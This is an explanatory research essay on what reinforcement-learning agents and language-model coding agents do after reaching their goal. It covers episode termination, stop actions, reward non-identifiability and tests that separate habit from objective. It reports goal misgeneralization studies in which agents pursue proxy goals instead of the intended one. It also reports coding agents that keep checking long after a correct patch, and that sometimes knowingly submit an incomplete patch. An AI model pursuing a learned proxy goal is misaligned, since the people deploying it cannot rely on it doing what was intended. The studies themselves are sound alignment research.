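Many projects would not detect it if a policy reached its goal and then lost the result. *SOLE-R1* (2026) tested robots for a fixed number of steps but counted a run as successful if it met the success condition at any moment, even if the robot had only briefly lifted an object. The paper describes this rule as consistent with earlier work. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) used two-armed robots on tasks such as lifting, stacking and handing over objects. Each run ended as soon as the robot succeeded or ran out of time, so a robot that had lifted an object never had to keep it in the air or put it down.

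*RLinf-VLA* (2025) describes a system for training vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The models are trained to succeed at least once per episode. With PPO, resetting the environment at success consistently produced a higher success rate than running every episode to its full length, for the same number of training steps.

The system can also use GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task and favors the better ones. With GRPO, the robot may keep moving until the episode ends, but the software can leave every step after success out of the update. Leaving out those steps improved scores on one group of tasks and had no clear benefit on ManiSkill. It also means the policy gets no training on them, so letting an episode run past the goal is not enough to teach a policy what to do there. The higher scores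 don't show whether the policies became better or worse at keeping their results, because a later failure doesn't reduce the score.

Before reinforcement learning, the robot policy in *π_RL* (2025) learned from 16,384 demonstrations produced by planning software. The researchers added 15 extra frames to the end of each demonstration to reinforce the idea that the motion was complete.

There is little direct evidence, and no known study trains a policy with termination at the goal, lets it keep running, and then examines what it does step by step. In *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025) had a suitable set-up, since they trained ManiSkill policies with early resets and tested them without. But they were studying whether learning improves when parallel simulations start at different points in a task, and found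 that it did on most of the tasks they tried.

A direct test would train two sets of policies on the same task, one with episodes that end at success and one with episodes that continue. It would then record how both move after success and whether the result lasts. ManiSkill already has a setting that controls whether a run resets at success, so the main extra work would be recording and classifying the movements.

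### Stopping as an action

Navigation researchers have studied stopping more directly, because many of their robots have to decide when they have arrived. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommended giving every navigation agent a "DONE" action to signal that it has finished. A robot that comes close to the goal but never chooses this action fails. Without such a rule, a robot could succeed by wandering around a building until it happened to cross the right spot.

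The paper also recommended a score called success weighted by path length (SPL). A failed run scores 0. A successful run scores the length of the shortest route divided by the distance the robot traveled. If the goal is 10 meters away and the robot goes 5 meters too far before coming back, it travels 20 meters and overshooting lowers its score from 1 to 0.5, even though it stops in the right place.

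*Navigation with RF Cues* (2026), which studies robots that use radio signals to find their way, still follows this convention. A run ends when the robot chooses "STOP" or reaches the step limit, and it counts as a success only if the last action was "STOP" and the robot was close enough to the goal. The training objective is to maximize average success weighted by path length (SPL), so the decision to stop directly affects what the robot learns.

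Suppose the four-cell corridor has such an action and continues beyond the goal in cell 3. The agent gets its reward of 1 only if it chooses "stop" in that cell, and stopping anywhere else ends the run with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, "stop" is worth 1 in cell 3. Moving right is worth 0.81, because the agent then has to move back before it can stop, which delays the reward by two moves. Cell 3 is no longer a terminal state, so the agent gets practice at acting there. It also has to recognize the cell, since the habit of moving right would carry it past the goal.

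*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) defines two scores for robots that follow written directions, which separate finding the goal from stopping there. The success rate counts runs in which the robot stops near the goal, typically within 3 meters. The oracle success rate counts runs in which it came that close at any point, as if it had a perfect rule for when to stop. If a robot passes within 3 meters of the goal in 70 of 100 runs but stops there in only 50, its oracle success rate is 70% and its success rate is 50%. The survey treats a large gap between the two as a sign that a policy has difficulty learning when to stop.

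The gap misses some stopping errors. A robot that stops 4 meters from the goal, having never been any closer, fails on both scores, even if one more step would have brought it within range. The gap also means something slightly different from the one in ManiSkill. A robot arm can lose its result through clumsiness or bad physics, while a navigation robot that passes its goal has usually either failed to recognize it or recognized it and failed to stop. Because choosing "STOP" ends the run, training covers the decision to stop but no actions after it.

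## Is behavior after the goal noise, habit or evidence of an objective?

If the wheeled robot keeps driving north past the cross, it may be pursuing a further objective, such as reaching the north wall, or it may be continuing out of habit. The movement may also be noise, an accident of training with no particular effect.

Each explanation predicts different behavior. If the movement is noise, it should change when the robot is retrained with a different random seed, the number that sets the network's starting weights and the random choices made in training. The retrained robot might turn east or spin on the spot. If the movement is a habit, it should resemble the robot's earlier driving and fail when circumstances change, so the robot would push against a new box in its path. If the robot is pursuing an objective, it should change its actions to keep producing the same outcome. It would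 drive around the box and stop driving north once it reached the wall.

The categories overlap somewhat. For example, a robot that often drove around boxes on its way to the cross may keep doing so out of habit after reaching it. But the categories' predictions differ enough for an observer to check them.

### Does unfamiliar mean random?

The robot never trained beyond the goal, so its situation there is off-distribution. That doesn't imply its actions there are random, although people often argue for noise on this basis. In the corridor example, training in the cells before the goal determined what the network did at the goal, and experiments with larger networks have found similar regularities.

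Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles, and this result was consistent across training seeds. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong target.

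Tests in which an agent runs past the coin don't show behavior after the goal, because the agent hasn't reached its goal. Another experiment comes closer: the researchers made the end wall permeable, so an agent could continue past the place where its successful training episodes had always ended. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Noise is a poor explanation for such a regular result. But the result doesn't distinguish habit from an objective, because an agent would move right whether it was repeating its usual movement or trying to get as far right as possible.

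The learning algorithm also trained a critic, which estimates the value of each situation and guides the policy's updates. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin did not discernibly change them. If the policy had been following these estimates, it would have stayed at the wall or returned to it. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. An observer may therefore infer one objective from such a system's policy and another from its critic.

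Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents act erratically outside their training distribution. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, and reaching the object ended the episode. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. After training, the researchers placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, repeating this 100 times for each of 276 pairs. Some pairs included colors and shapes that no agent had trained on.

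If the choices were coherent, it should be possible to give each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, such that

P(A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a difference of 1 into about 73%. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, even though training had never required the agents to rank the objects.

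The preferences also reflected each agent's training history. Agents tended to choose objects that shared a feature with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than color. A preference for features of the first goal persisted after another 3 million steps of training on a second goal, even when that goal lacked those features. This is strong evidence against assuming that off-distribution behavior is noise. It is weaker evidence that the agents had objectives, because an agent could have a habit of approaching anything cross-shaped. The test runs also ended when the agent reached an object, so they don't show what it would have done next.

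A network that has stopped responding to its surroundings can also be predictable. Kang and colleagues observed constant outputs on unfamiliar inputs. For a network that sorts inputs into categories, this constant is close to each category's share of the training data. A policy trained to imitate a teacher is also a classifier, with actions as its categories. If the effect extends to policies, a robot whose teacher chose "drive north" 70% of the time would drive north about 70% of the time in unfamiliar situations, which could look like a strong habit. Kang and colleagues say they can't yet specify exactly when the effect occurs.

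### When seeds disagree

Noise should vary between random seeds, but it is less safe to infer that behavior is noise because it varies between seeds. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the training domain. In each of these fields, models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed scored alike on ordinary tests but diverged on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe behavior outside the training conditions. Greater difficulty alone would not explain this divergence, because it would have made all the models worse together.

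Ending every episode at the goal is an extreme case of underspecification. A policy that takes the best route to the cross gets the highest possible return whatever it would do next, so nothing in training favors one continuation over another. Different seeds can therefore produce different continuations, but each might still be purposeful. One seed could produce a robot that seeks the north wall and another a robot that seeks corners, and both might drive around a box to get there. D'Amour and colleagues similarly found that changing the seed could lead their models to rely on different shortcuts.

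An observer therefore has to run the same trained robot repeatedly to see whether it behaves consistently, and repeat the training to see whether it reliably produces the behavior. If ten retrained robots all drive north, the movement is probably not an accident, but it could be either a habit or an objective. If they go in different directions, chance determined what each robot learned, but each may still have learned something definite.

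Later work suggests that disagreement between seeds depends on the model and the situation. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of language models trained from different seeds. The predictions became more alike early in training, diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and smaller ones never did. Agreement also came faster and more reliably for common words than for rare ones. If the same holds for agents, larger ones may agree more about what to do after the goal, but agents trained from different seeds should agree least in situations where they had the least training, such as after a goal that ends the episode.

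### A mouse without its cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined the internal workings of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to control a mouse in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right, and reaching it ended the episode. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues then moved the cheese elsewhere and, in some experiments, removed it.

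When the cheese was not in the top right of the maze, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes diverged. Always guessing that the mouse would get the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a prediction based on three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the length of the route. An agent whose only goal was to reach the cheese in as few steps as possible would ignore straight-line distance. The researchers concluded that the network had several goals and that the situation determined which one it pursued.

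With the cheese removed, the mouse still favored a path toward the top right, and squares farther from this path were generally less likely to be on its route. In some mazes, though, it settled short of the corner.

The experiments without cheese come close to a test of behavior after the goal, though the mouse had not eaten anything. The network has no memory and chooses each action from the current image alone. If the run continued after the mouse ate the cheese and the cheese disappeared, the image would show the mouse in a maze with no cheese, as in the experiments. If the cheese had been far from the top right, the mouse would probably head toward that corner. A mouse that had never found any cheese would do the same, so this behavior would not show that the mouse had finished one job and started another.

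Mini and colleagues also found evidence that the network tracks its target flexibly. Eleven of the 128 channels in a middle layer responded to the position of the cheese. When the researchers set one of the layer's 32,768 values, in a single channel, to +5.5, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the place in the maze corresponding to that value. A fixed sequence of movements could not be redirected like that. The edit worked less well for places far from the path to the top right, so the mouse's usual direction still influenced where it went. This network combines a flexible pursuit of cheese, which has no target once the cheese is gone, with a more general tendency to go up and to the right.

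### Two rewards that training cannot tell apart

There is also a mathematical objection to inferring an agent's objective from its behavior after the goal. One reward function, suited to a maximizer, gives the robot a reward of 1 for every step on the cross, as in the continuing version of the task. Another, suited to a satisficer, gives 1 for the first arrival and nothing afterwards. If the run continued forever, only the first would reward the robot for staying.

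Now suppose every episode ends on arrival. A robot that arrives gets a single reward of 1 under either function, and one that never arrives gets nothing. Since both functions give every episode the same return, they also produce the same updates, and training from the same seed would produce identical networks. Nobody could tell from the training data or the finished network which function the programmer had used.

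Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved general results of this kind for reward learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward function from data such as an expert's behavior. Several reward functions can fit even unlimited data equally well. In particular, an observer who knows the exact return of every possible episode still can't determine the reward for a transition that the agent can never reach. If reaching the cross always ends the run, any step from the cross is such a transition.

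They also considered inferring the reward in one environment and using it in another. If the reward can depend on which state an action leads to, the inferred reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the same action leads to a different state in the new environment. Leaving the robot running changes the environment in this way. In training, every action on the cross led nowhere, but now "drive north" leads to the next tile.

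A later extension, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), notes that this ambiguity is often harmless, because all the remaining reward functions may lead to the same outcome in a given application. That is true of a robot that someone always switches off at the cross, but not of one that stays on.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines how training can leave an agent pursuing the wrong goal. In its example, the true goal is for a mouse to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is for it to reach the corner where the cheese usually is. The paper calls a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. Ordinary training maximizes average return, so it can fail to correct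 a mistake that appears only in rare levels. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that gets within 0.02 of the best possible average return may therefore leave this behavior uncorrected.

Their remedy is to train on levels that an adversary chooses for their high regret, the gap between the return a policy gets and the best return available. If a mouse ignored the cheese, the adversary would move the cheese away from the corner. The researchers proved that an ideal version of this training prevents goal misgeneralization. In their experiments, practical versions reduced it but did not always prevent it. Langosco and colleagues had already reduced it a great deal in CoinRun with a simpler change, by putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels.

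Neither method can separate the maximizing robot from the satisficing one if every episode ends at the cross, because the share of distinguishing levels is then zero and the adversary has none to choose from. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume access to distinguishing levels and to a reliable reward in them. Meeting that assumption here would mean letting some episodes continue after the robot reaches the cross and deciding what it should do next.

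Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make a broader objection. Many tests for goals compare an agent's actions with the best actions for a proposed goal. The paper imagines a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so these tests can't distinguish a mouse that wanders at random from one that is seeking cheese.

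Goal-directedness is hard to measure after an agent reaches a terminal state, because the training reward no longer favors any action over another. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a score that runs from 0 for an agent that acts randomly to 1 for one that makes full use of its capabilities. After the goal, neither agent earns any further reward, so the two ends of the scale coincide and the score is undefined. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness indicates only how well an observer's formal model fits a system, and is not an objective measure.

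### What a trained network can still reveal

The reply is that these arguments limit what anyone can infer from training, but researchers can still experiment on the trained network. Langosco and colleagues draw on a distinction between two reasons an observer may be unable to identify a reward function. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best behavior in any situation, so no test could detect it. Other reward functions lead to different best behavior in some situations, but the observer hasn't yet seen the agent in any of them. The maximizing and satisficing rewards are of the second kind, because the best behavior under each differs as soon as the robot is free to leave the cross.

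A test of this kind shows which description fits the network, which may not be the one the programmer had in mind. Training with either reward function produces the same network, so the network can't have learned what one function rewards after the goal rather than what the other does. Its behavior after the goal comes from how it generalizes. Knowing that behavior is still useful to anyone who plans to leave the robot running.

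The problem of the missing cheese is also easier to handle if the observer sets the training reward aside and proposes outcomes that the behavior might serve. For example, the observer can rank the robot's actions after the cross by how well they serve the goal "reach the north wall". Rajcic and Søgaard also worry about how finely to specify a goal. They ask, for instance, whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one. An experimenter can test this by replacing the cheese, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested.

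In another game from Langosco and colleagues, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In tests, there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. It seems to have learned to approach anything that looked like a key, rather than to maximize how many keys it had. In training, these had amounted to the same thing. But the game also displayed the collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those, which an agent tracking its number of keys would have no reason to do.

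The same researchers tried a formal test of whether a path through a small grid came from an "agent" pursuing some goal square or a "device" following a rule that serves no goal. For each explanation, the test adds up the path's probability under every possible goal or rule, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. A policy that reliably went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, the same as one that went to the goal's actual location. A policy that had memorized one path, and got stuck when it started elsewhere, had a probability of about 0.07. The researchers caution that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments and that sensible starting weights for the goals are hard to choose.

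Animal researchers have a simpler test for telling habits from goal-directed behavior, described in *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of work on prediction in brains and machines. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less desirable, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and gives it the lever again without delivering any food. The rat should now press less if it was pressing to get food, but carry on if pressing has become a habit. Rats tended to cut back after moderate training and keep pressing after extensive training.

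A lever press looks the same whether it comes from habit or goal-directed control, and *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out that the two can also produce an action jointly. Watching a robot drive north therefore reveals much less about why it does so than changing something and watching again.

### How much a detour is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much more informative one observation is than another. The observer starts with a probability for each explanation, multiplies it by the likelihood of the new observation under that explanation, and rescales the results so that they add to 1. The starting probabilities and likelihoods below are invented for illustration. The robot first keeps driving north past the cross, and then drives around a new obstacle.

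| | Objective | Habit | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood of continued effort | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Probability after continued effort | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Likelihood of rerouting | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Probability after rerouting | 0.82 | 0.17 | under 0.01 |

For the first update, the products are 0.18, 0.30 and 0.03, which add up to 0.51. Dividing each by 0.51 gives the probabilities in the third row. Continued effort makes noise unlikely, but it is almost as likely under a habit as under an objective, so habit remains the most probable explanation. Rerouting is eight times as likely under an objective as under a habit, so it makes an objective more probable than a habit. If the robot had pushed against the obstacle instead, the probabilities would have been about 0.11 for an objective, 0.80 for a habit and 0.09 for noise.

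The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.10 for rerouting out of habit, which is reasonable if the obstacle is unlike any the robot has met. If the robot trained in rooms full of similar obstacles, driving around one may itself be a habit. Raising the figure to 0.50 makes objective and habit almost equally likely, at 0.49 and 0.51. Similarly, the jumps CoinRun agents made on their way past the coin are fairly weak evidence of an objective, because the agents had practiced such jumps throughout training.

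The result also depends on the starting probabilities. An observer who began with 0.05 for an objective, 0.65 for a habit and 0.30 for noise would end up at 0.48 for an objective and 0.52 for a habit after the same two observations. Even a high probability for "objective" doesn't show which objective the robot has. It might be heading for the wall, a charger next to the wall, or the brightest part of the room.

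Language models also pick up habits from their pretraining text. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. A language model that seems anxious may be extrapolating from text about how anxious people respond, and none of the studies had ruled this out. Similarly, a model that keeps polishing a finished report may be continuing a pattern from text in which people do the same. Continued effort is therefore more likely if habit is the explanation, which makes the behavior of idle language-model agents harder to interpret.

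### A test that could separate them

An experiment could apply the comparison suggested for ManiSkill to two groups of wheeled robots that differ only in when their training episodes end. The first group's episodes end when the robot reaches the cross, and the second group's continue for another 50 steps. Both groups receive a small penalty for moving and none for standing still. Without that penalty, the second group would gain experience from the extra steps but have no incentive to stop rather than keep driving.

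Each group needs several seeds, perhaps ten. If the experimenters run each of ten robots 100 times, they have 1,000 runs but only ten independent results of training. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, used simulations to show that variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another. The same applies to a claim that one way of ending episodes produces more restless robots than another.

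After training, the experimenters freeze the networks, let the robots keep running after they reach the cross, and record every step. They then repeat the runs, changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Noise | Habit | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different seed | The movement varies | Most robots repeat their usual movement | The outcome may vary, but each robot pursues its own consistently |
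| A blocked route | No systematic response | The robot pushes on or gets stuck | The robot finds another way |
| A cost for acting | No systematic response | The robot accepts or avoids the cost regardless of where the route leads | The robot accepts the cost when the outcome requires it |
| A changed target | No systematic response | The robot keeps to its old direction | The robot follows the target |

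The obstacle blocking the route should be unfamiliar, for the reason given above. The experimenters should also put the same obstacle in front of the cross. A robot that can't get around it on the way to its trained goal lacks the skill, so its failure to do so after reaching the goal is little evidence about its objectives. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent on a grid chose worse actions, and with less certainty, as the grid grew and the obstacles became denser, even though its goal had not changed.

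Any penalty used in this test has to come from something the robot can observe and has already learned about, because a frozen policy doesn't receive rewards and changing them would not affect its behavior. For example, rough tiles could carry a larger penalty throughout training. The experimenters could then lay rough tiles across the robot's path between the cross and the north wall, sometimes leaving a smooth way around them and sometimes not. A robot that takes the smooth way when it can, and crosses the rough tiles only when there is no other route to the wall, is behaving as if reaching the wall were an objective.

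To change the target, the experimenters must guess what the robot is pursuing. If they suspect the north wall, they could extend the floor to the north and put a similar wall to the east. They could also adapt the rat test to the robot. During training, a colored light would indicate which of two crosses currently earns a reward, and the light would change after the robot arrived. The robot is responding to the change in reward if it sets off for the other cross, but not if it keeps driving north.

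Schulz and Scheuber recommend comparing a machine with an identical copy that has not had the same experience. For a robot with memory, the experimenters could start one copy on the cross and compare it with another that drove there. If the two behave differently, the robot's history affects what it does next, as it should for a satisficer that stops because it has achieved something. A network without memory would respond the same way in both cases as long as its current observations were the same.

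Comparing the two training groups shows how much the behavior depends on ending episodes at the goal. If only the robots whose episodes ended at the cross keep driving, their lack of practice after reaching it is a large part of the explanation, though they might be driving out of habit or toward an objective that training had no opportunity to correct. If robots in both groups keep driving, even though driving reduced the second group's reward for 50 steps per episode, lack of practice can't be the whole explanation. The experimenters would then have to find out whether the robots in the second group had failed to learn that stopping was better or were gaining something in exchange for the lost reward.

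## Do language-model agents learn when to stop?

A language-model agent usually ends its own run, so training can teach it when to stop, much as it does for a navigation robot with a "DONE" action. Current agents still tend to stop late, which may be partly due to how training assigns credit.

### One episode, from prompt to grader

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. A special token marks the end of the text, so stopping is an action like any other, and training can raise or lower its probability. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) defines a text as infinitely long if the end token never appears in it.

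In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, to fix problems in software. In a typical training episode, the harness (the software that runs the model's tools and passes it messages) first gives the model brief instructions and a description of the problem. The model writes some reasoning and a tool call, such as a request to open a file. The harness runs the tool and adds its output to the text, and the model writes another turn. This repeats until the model writes a reply without a tool call, which ends the episode. A grader then runs hidden tests on the changed code to check that the problem is gone and that nothing else broke. Before any adjustment for length or cutoffs, the reward is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise.

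During training, the model attempts each task eight times. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the eight, divided by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. If four attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1 and each failure about −1. Every token the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, from the first word of reasoning to the end-of-turn token of the last reply. Tool outputs receive none, because the model didn't write them.

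The policy-gradient sum still stops at the last step of the episode, as it did in the corridor, but now the agent chooses which step is last. Training contains no text, tool output or reward after the final end-of-turn token. The sum includes every step up to that point, so an agent that fixes a bug at step 30 and submits at step 48 is trained on the 18 steps it takes after meeting its goal, unlike the wheeled robot on its cross.

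### What one more check is worth

Suppose an agent has written a patch (a code change) that has a 0.80 probability of passing the hidden tests. It can check its work before submitting, and each check reduces its reward by 0.02.

| Extra checks | Probability of passing | Total cost | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.83 |

Training favors exactly one check. It would favor two if checks carried no penalty, and none if each carried a penalty above 0.06. The paperclip agent used the same comparison to decide whether to recount. Here the agent doesn't have to make the comparison itself, because training over many attempts gives it a tendency to check once.

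Most of these worthwhile checks look unnecessary in hindsight. In 100 attempts, about 80 patches are already right. If checking never breaks a good patch, it fixes 6 of the others, so 86 attempts succeed, and in 80 of those the check changed nothing. The agent can't skip those 80 checks because it can't see the hidden tests and doesn't know which patches are wrong.

The incentive can also be too weak for an agent to learn from quickly. Each attempt either passes or fails, so small differences in the average are hard to distinguish from chance. The gap between one check and none is 0.04, and it takes about 700 attempts of each kind for that gap to be twice its standard error. The gap between one check and two is only 0.01, which takes about 9,300 attempts of each kind. Kim and colleagues collected 256 attempts per update for 200 updates in each of five training rounds, or 51,200 per round,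 spread over several hundred tasks. An agent could easily learn that checking helps long before it learns when to stop checking.

### How training recipes treat length and cutoffs

Few recipes charge for each check. Kim and colleagues charge for text instead. If a successful attempt contains n tokens written by the model, its reward is

R = 1, if n ≤ N

R = 1 − α ln(n/N), if n > N

where N is a free allowance and α sets the strength of the penalty. With an allowance of 10,000 tokens and α at 0.1, figures chosen here for illustration, an attempt of 20,000 tokens earns 0.93 and one of 40,000 earns 0.86. Every doubling costs the same. The penalty applies only to successes, so an agent on its way to failure gains nothing by giving up sooner.

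The researchers added the penalty in the third round because the model's reasoning kept getting longer. The penalty limited the length without noticeably hurting performance. But the software discards any task on which all eight attempts succeed before applying the penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't train the agent to be brief on tasks it always solves, where a further check is least likely to help.

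Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, trained the same base model but had less success with length penalties. They measured progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects. With a penalty on input length and number of turns, the agent's score peaked at 60.0% after 250 updates, then fell to 20.3% by update 350. Their final recipe has no length penalty. An earlier version with a different penalty reached 61.4%, so the drop may depend on the form of the penalty or on the rest of the recipe. Most of their comparisons also rest on a single run.

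Training recipes differ more sharply in how they treat an agent that has the right patch but runs out of time. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that about 24.3% of the training runs that hit a limit without submitting had solved the problem. It attributes this to underconfidence, which led the agent to verify its work repeatedly, and to the agent's own tests, which were too strict for its patch to pass.

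| Recipe | Correct patch, submitted | Correct patch, cut off at a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 1, minus any length penalty | 0.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1 | 0, or −1 in later training |
| *SWE-Master* | 1 | Submitted automatically, with a penalty coefficient of 0.5 |

Giving a cut-off run a score of 0 creates the strongest incentive to submit, but it also makes the agent less likely to repeat the good work that led to the patch. Half credit protects that work but weakens the incentive to finish. Some other recipes leave cut-off runs out of the update, so an agent that gets stuck in a loop isn't trained to avoid looping.

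An agent may also fail to stop because it can't use the stopping action. Kim and colleagues first tried a harness in which the model had to call a dedicated "finish" tool, and about 96% of the untrained model's runs hit the turn limit. They then built a simpler harness, in which any reply without a tool call ends the run. Without any training, the share of problems the model solved rose from 8.3% to 37.2%. The new harness also had different tools, so the gain can't all be attributed to the stopping rule. A much larger model solved 66.5% with either harness.

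Agents also sometimes stop too early, though this is rarer. When the trained agent failed after about step 80, it had usually acknowledged that its patch was incomplete and submitted it anyway.

### Credit for work done after the answer

When training gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit, it makes any pointless checks more likely, along with the work that solved the problem.

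Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, looked for this effect in a model learning to solve mathematics problems. They trained it with GRPO, the group-comparison algorithm also used in robot training. For each solution, they found the first sentence by which a program could extract the correct answer, then counted words related to checking before and after it. Both counts rose during training. Among attempts at the same problem, successful ones also repeated their answers more often than unsuccessful ones, so repetition tended to come with positive credit.

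This reinforces pointless checks only if they are more common in successes than in failures. If they were equally common in both, the positive and negative updates would roughly cancel. Wei and colleagues found a correlation that meets this condition, but counting words can't show which checks were pointless. Some attempts may have succeeded because the model checked more, and in those cases the checks should be reinforced.

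One way to reduce reasoning that continues after the answer appears is to edit the training data. The software takes a successful attempt, cuts the reasoning shortly after the answer, and has the model write its final reply from there. If the reply is still correct, the edited version scores 1 and the original scores 0. Wrong attempts score −1. Both versions share the reasoning that found the answer, so the software leaves that part out of the original's update to avoid penalizing it. In tests on mathematics, science questions and programming, the method shortened the reasoning, mainly the part after the answer, and performance stayed about the same.

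A plain length penalty can't make this distinction. *Know When to Stop* (2026) compared reasoning of similar length from a 4-billion-parameter model and found more unproductive self-reflection in wrong solutions than in right ones. This is compatible with the finding that successful attempts repeat themselves more, because doubting an answer is different from restating it. A length penalty treats both alike.

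### How much work follows the solution

Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, measured how long coding agents keep working after they have a correct patch. They saved the code after every step of a run and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version to find the first correct patch. The agent did not have this information during the run. On SWE-bench Verified, the open model Qwen3-Coder had its first correct patch at a median of step 30 and stopped at a median of step 48. In successful runs, the median share of steps taken after the first correct patch was 35% for Qwen3-Coder, 36% for GPT-6 Luna, 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 60% for Laguna-XS.2.

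The agents spent most of that time checking their work. Running tests, writing new ones and building the project took up 48–63% of the later steps, and reading or searching the code took another 15–29%. Further changes to the source code made up only 2–6% in most settings.

Not all of this work is waste, because an agent can't stop at its first correct patch without knowing which patch that is. The nearest rule it could follow is to stop after its first edit. Among the Qwen3-Coder runs that reached a correct patch on SWE-bench Verified, the first edit was correct in 82%, so this rule would have lost the other 18%. Continuing lost only 1%, the runs in which the agent later broke its patch and never repaired it. With another model on the harder SWE-bench Pro, the first edit was correct in just 38% of such runs, and continuing lost 4%. These agents could probably stop sooner than they do, but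 stopping after the first edit would lose more correct patches than continuing does.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls surplus reasoning "verbose" if it leaves the outcome unchanged and "harmful" if it loses a correct answer. The paper points out that if reasoning never went backwards, correctness would be absorbing, meaning that the model would keep the right answer once it had it. Coding agents fall well short of that. On problems in nine programming languages, Laguna-XS.2 broke a correct patch in 39% of the runs that had reached one. It repaired the patch in 31% and ended with a wrong one in the other 8%.

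It might be fairer to start counting when the agent has seen enough to know that it is done. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) looks for this evidence in the agent's own run, such as a successful run of the project's existing tests, and counts the steps from there until the agent declares the task complete or hands it to a human. It also counts repeated requests separately from new ones. But a successful test may not have run the faulty code, in which case another check would still be sensible.

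Models that reason at length before answering also reason for longer than they need to. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that, across five such models, 41–52% of the reasoning came after the model first reached its final answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) interrupted six models at many points, asked for an answer 16 times at each, and found that on average 64.3% of the reasoning came after the point of highest accuracy. The second figure probably overstates how much reasoning a model could skip, because it relies on picking the best point afterwards from noisy measurements.

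### Searches that the agent itself judges useless

Search agents also keep going, often without having found anything. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports that 77–94% of the stretches of searching it examined added no new evidence. It describes much of the long tail of searching as rational because the agent still lacks the answer. To test this claim, an experimenter has to control whether more searching could help and know how the agent interprets the results.

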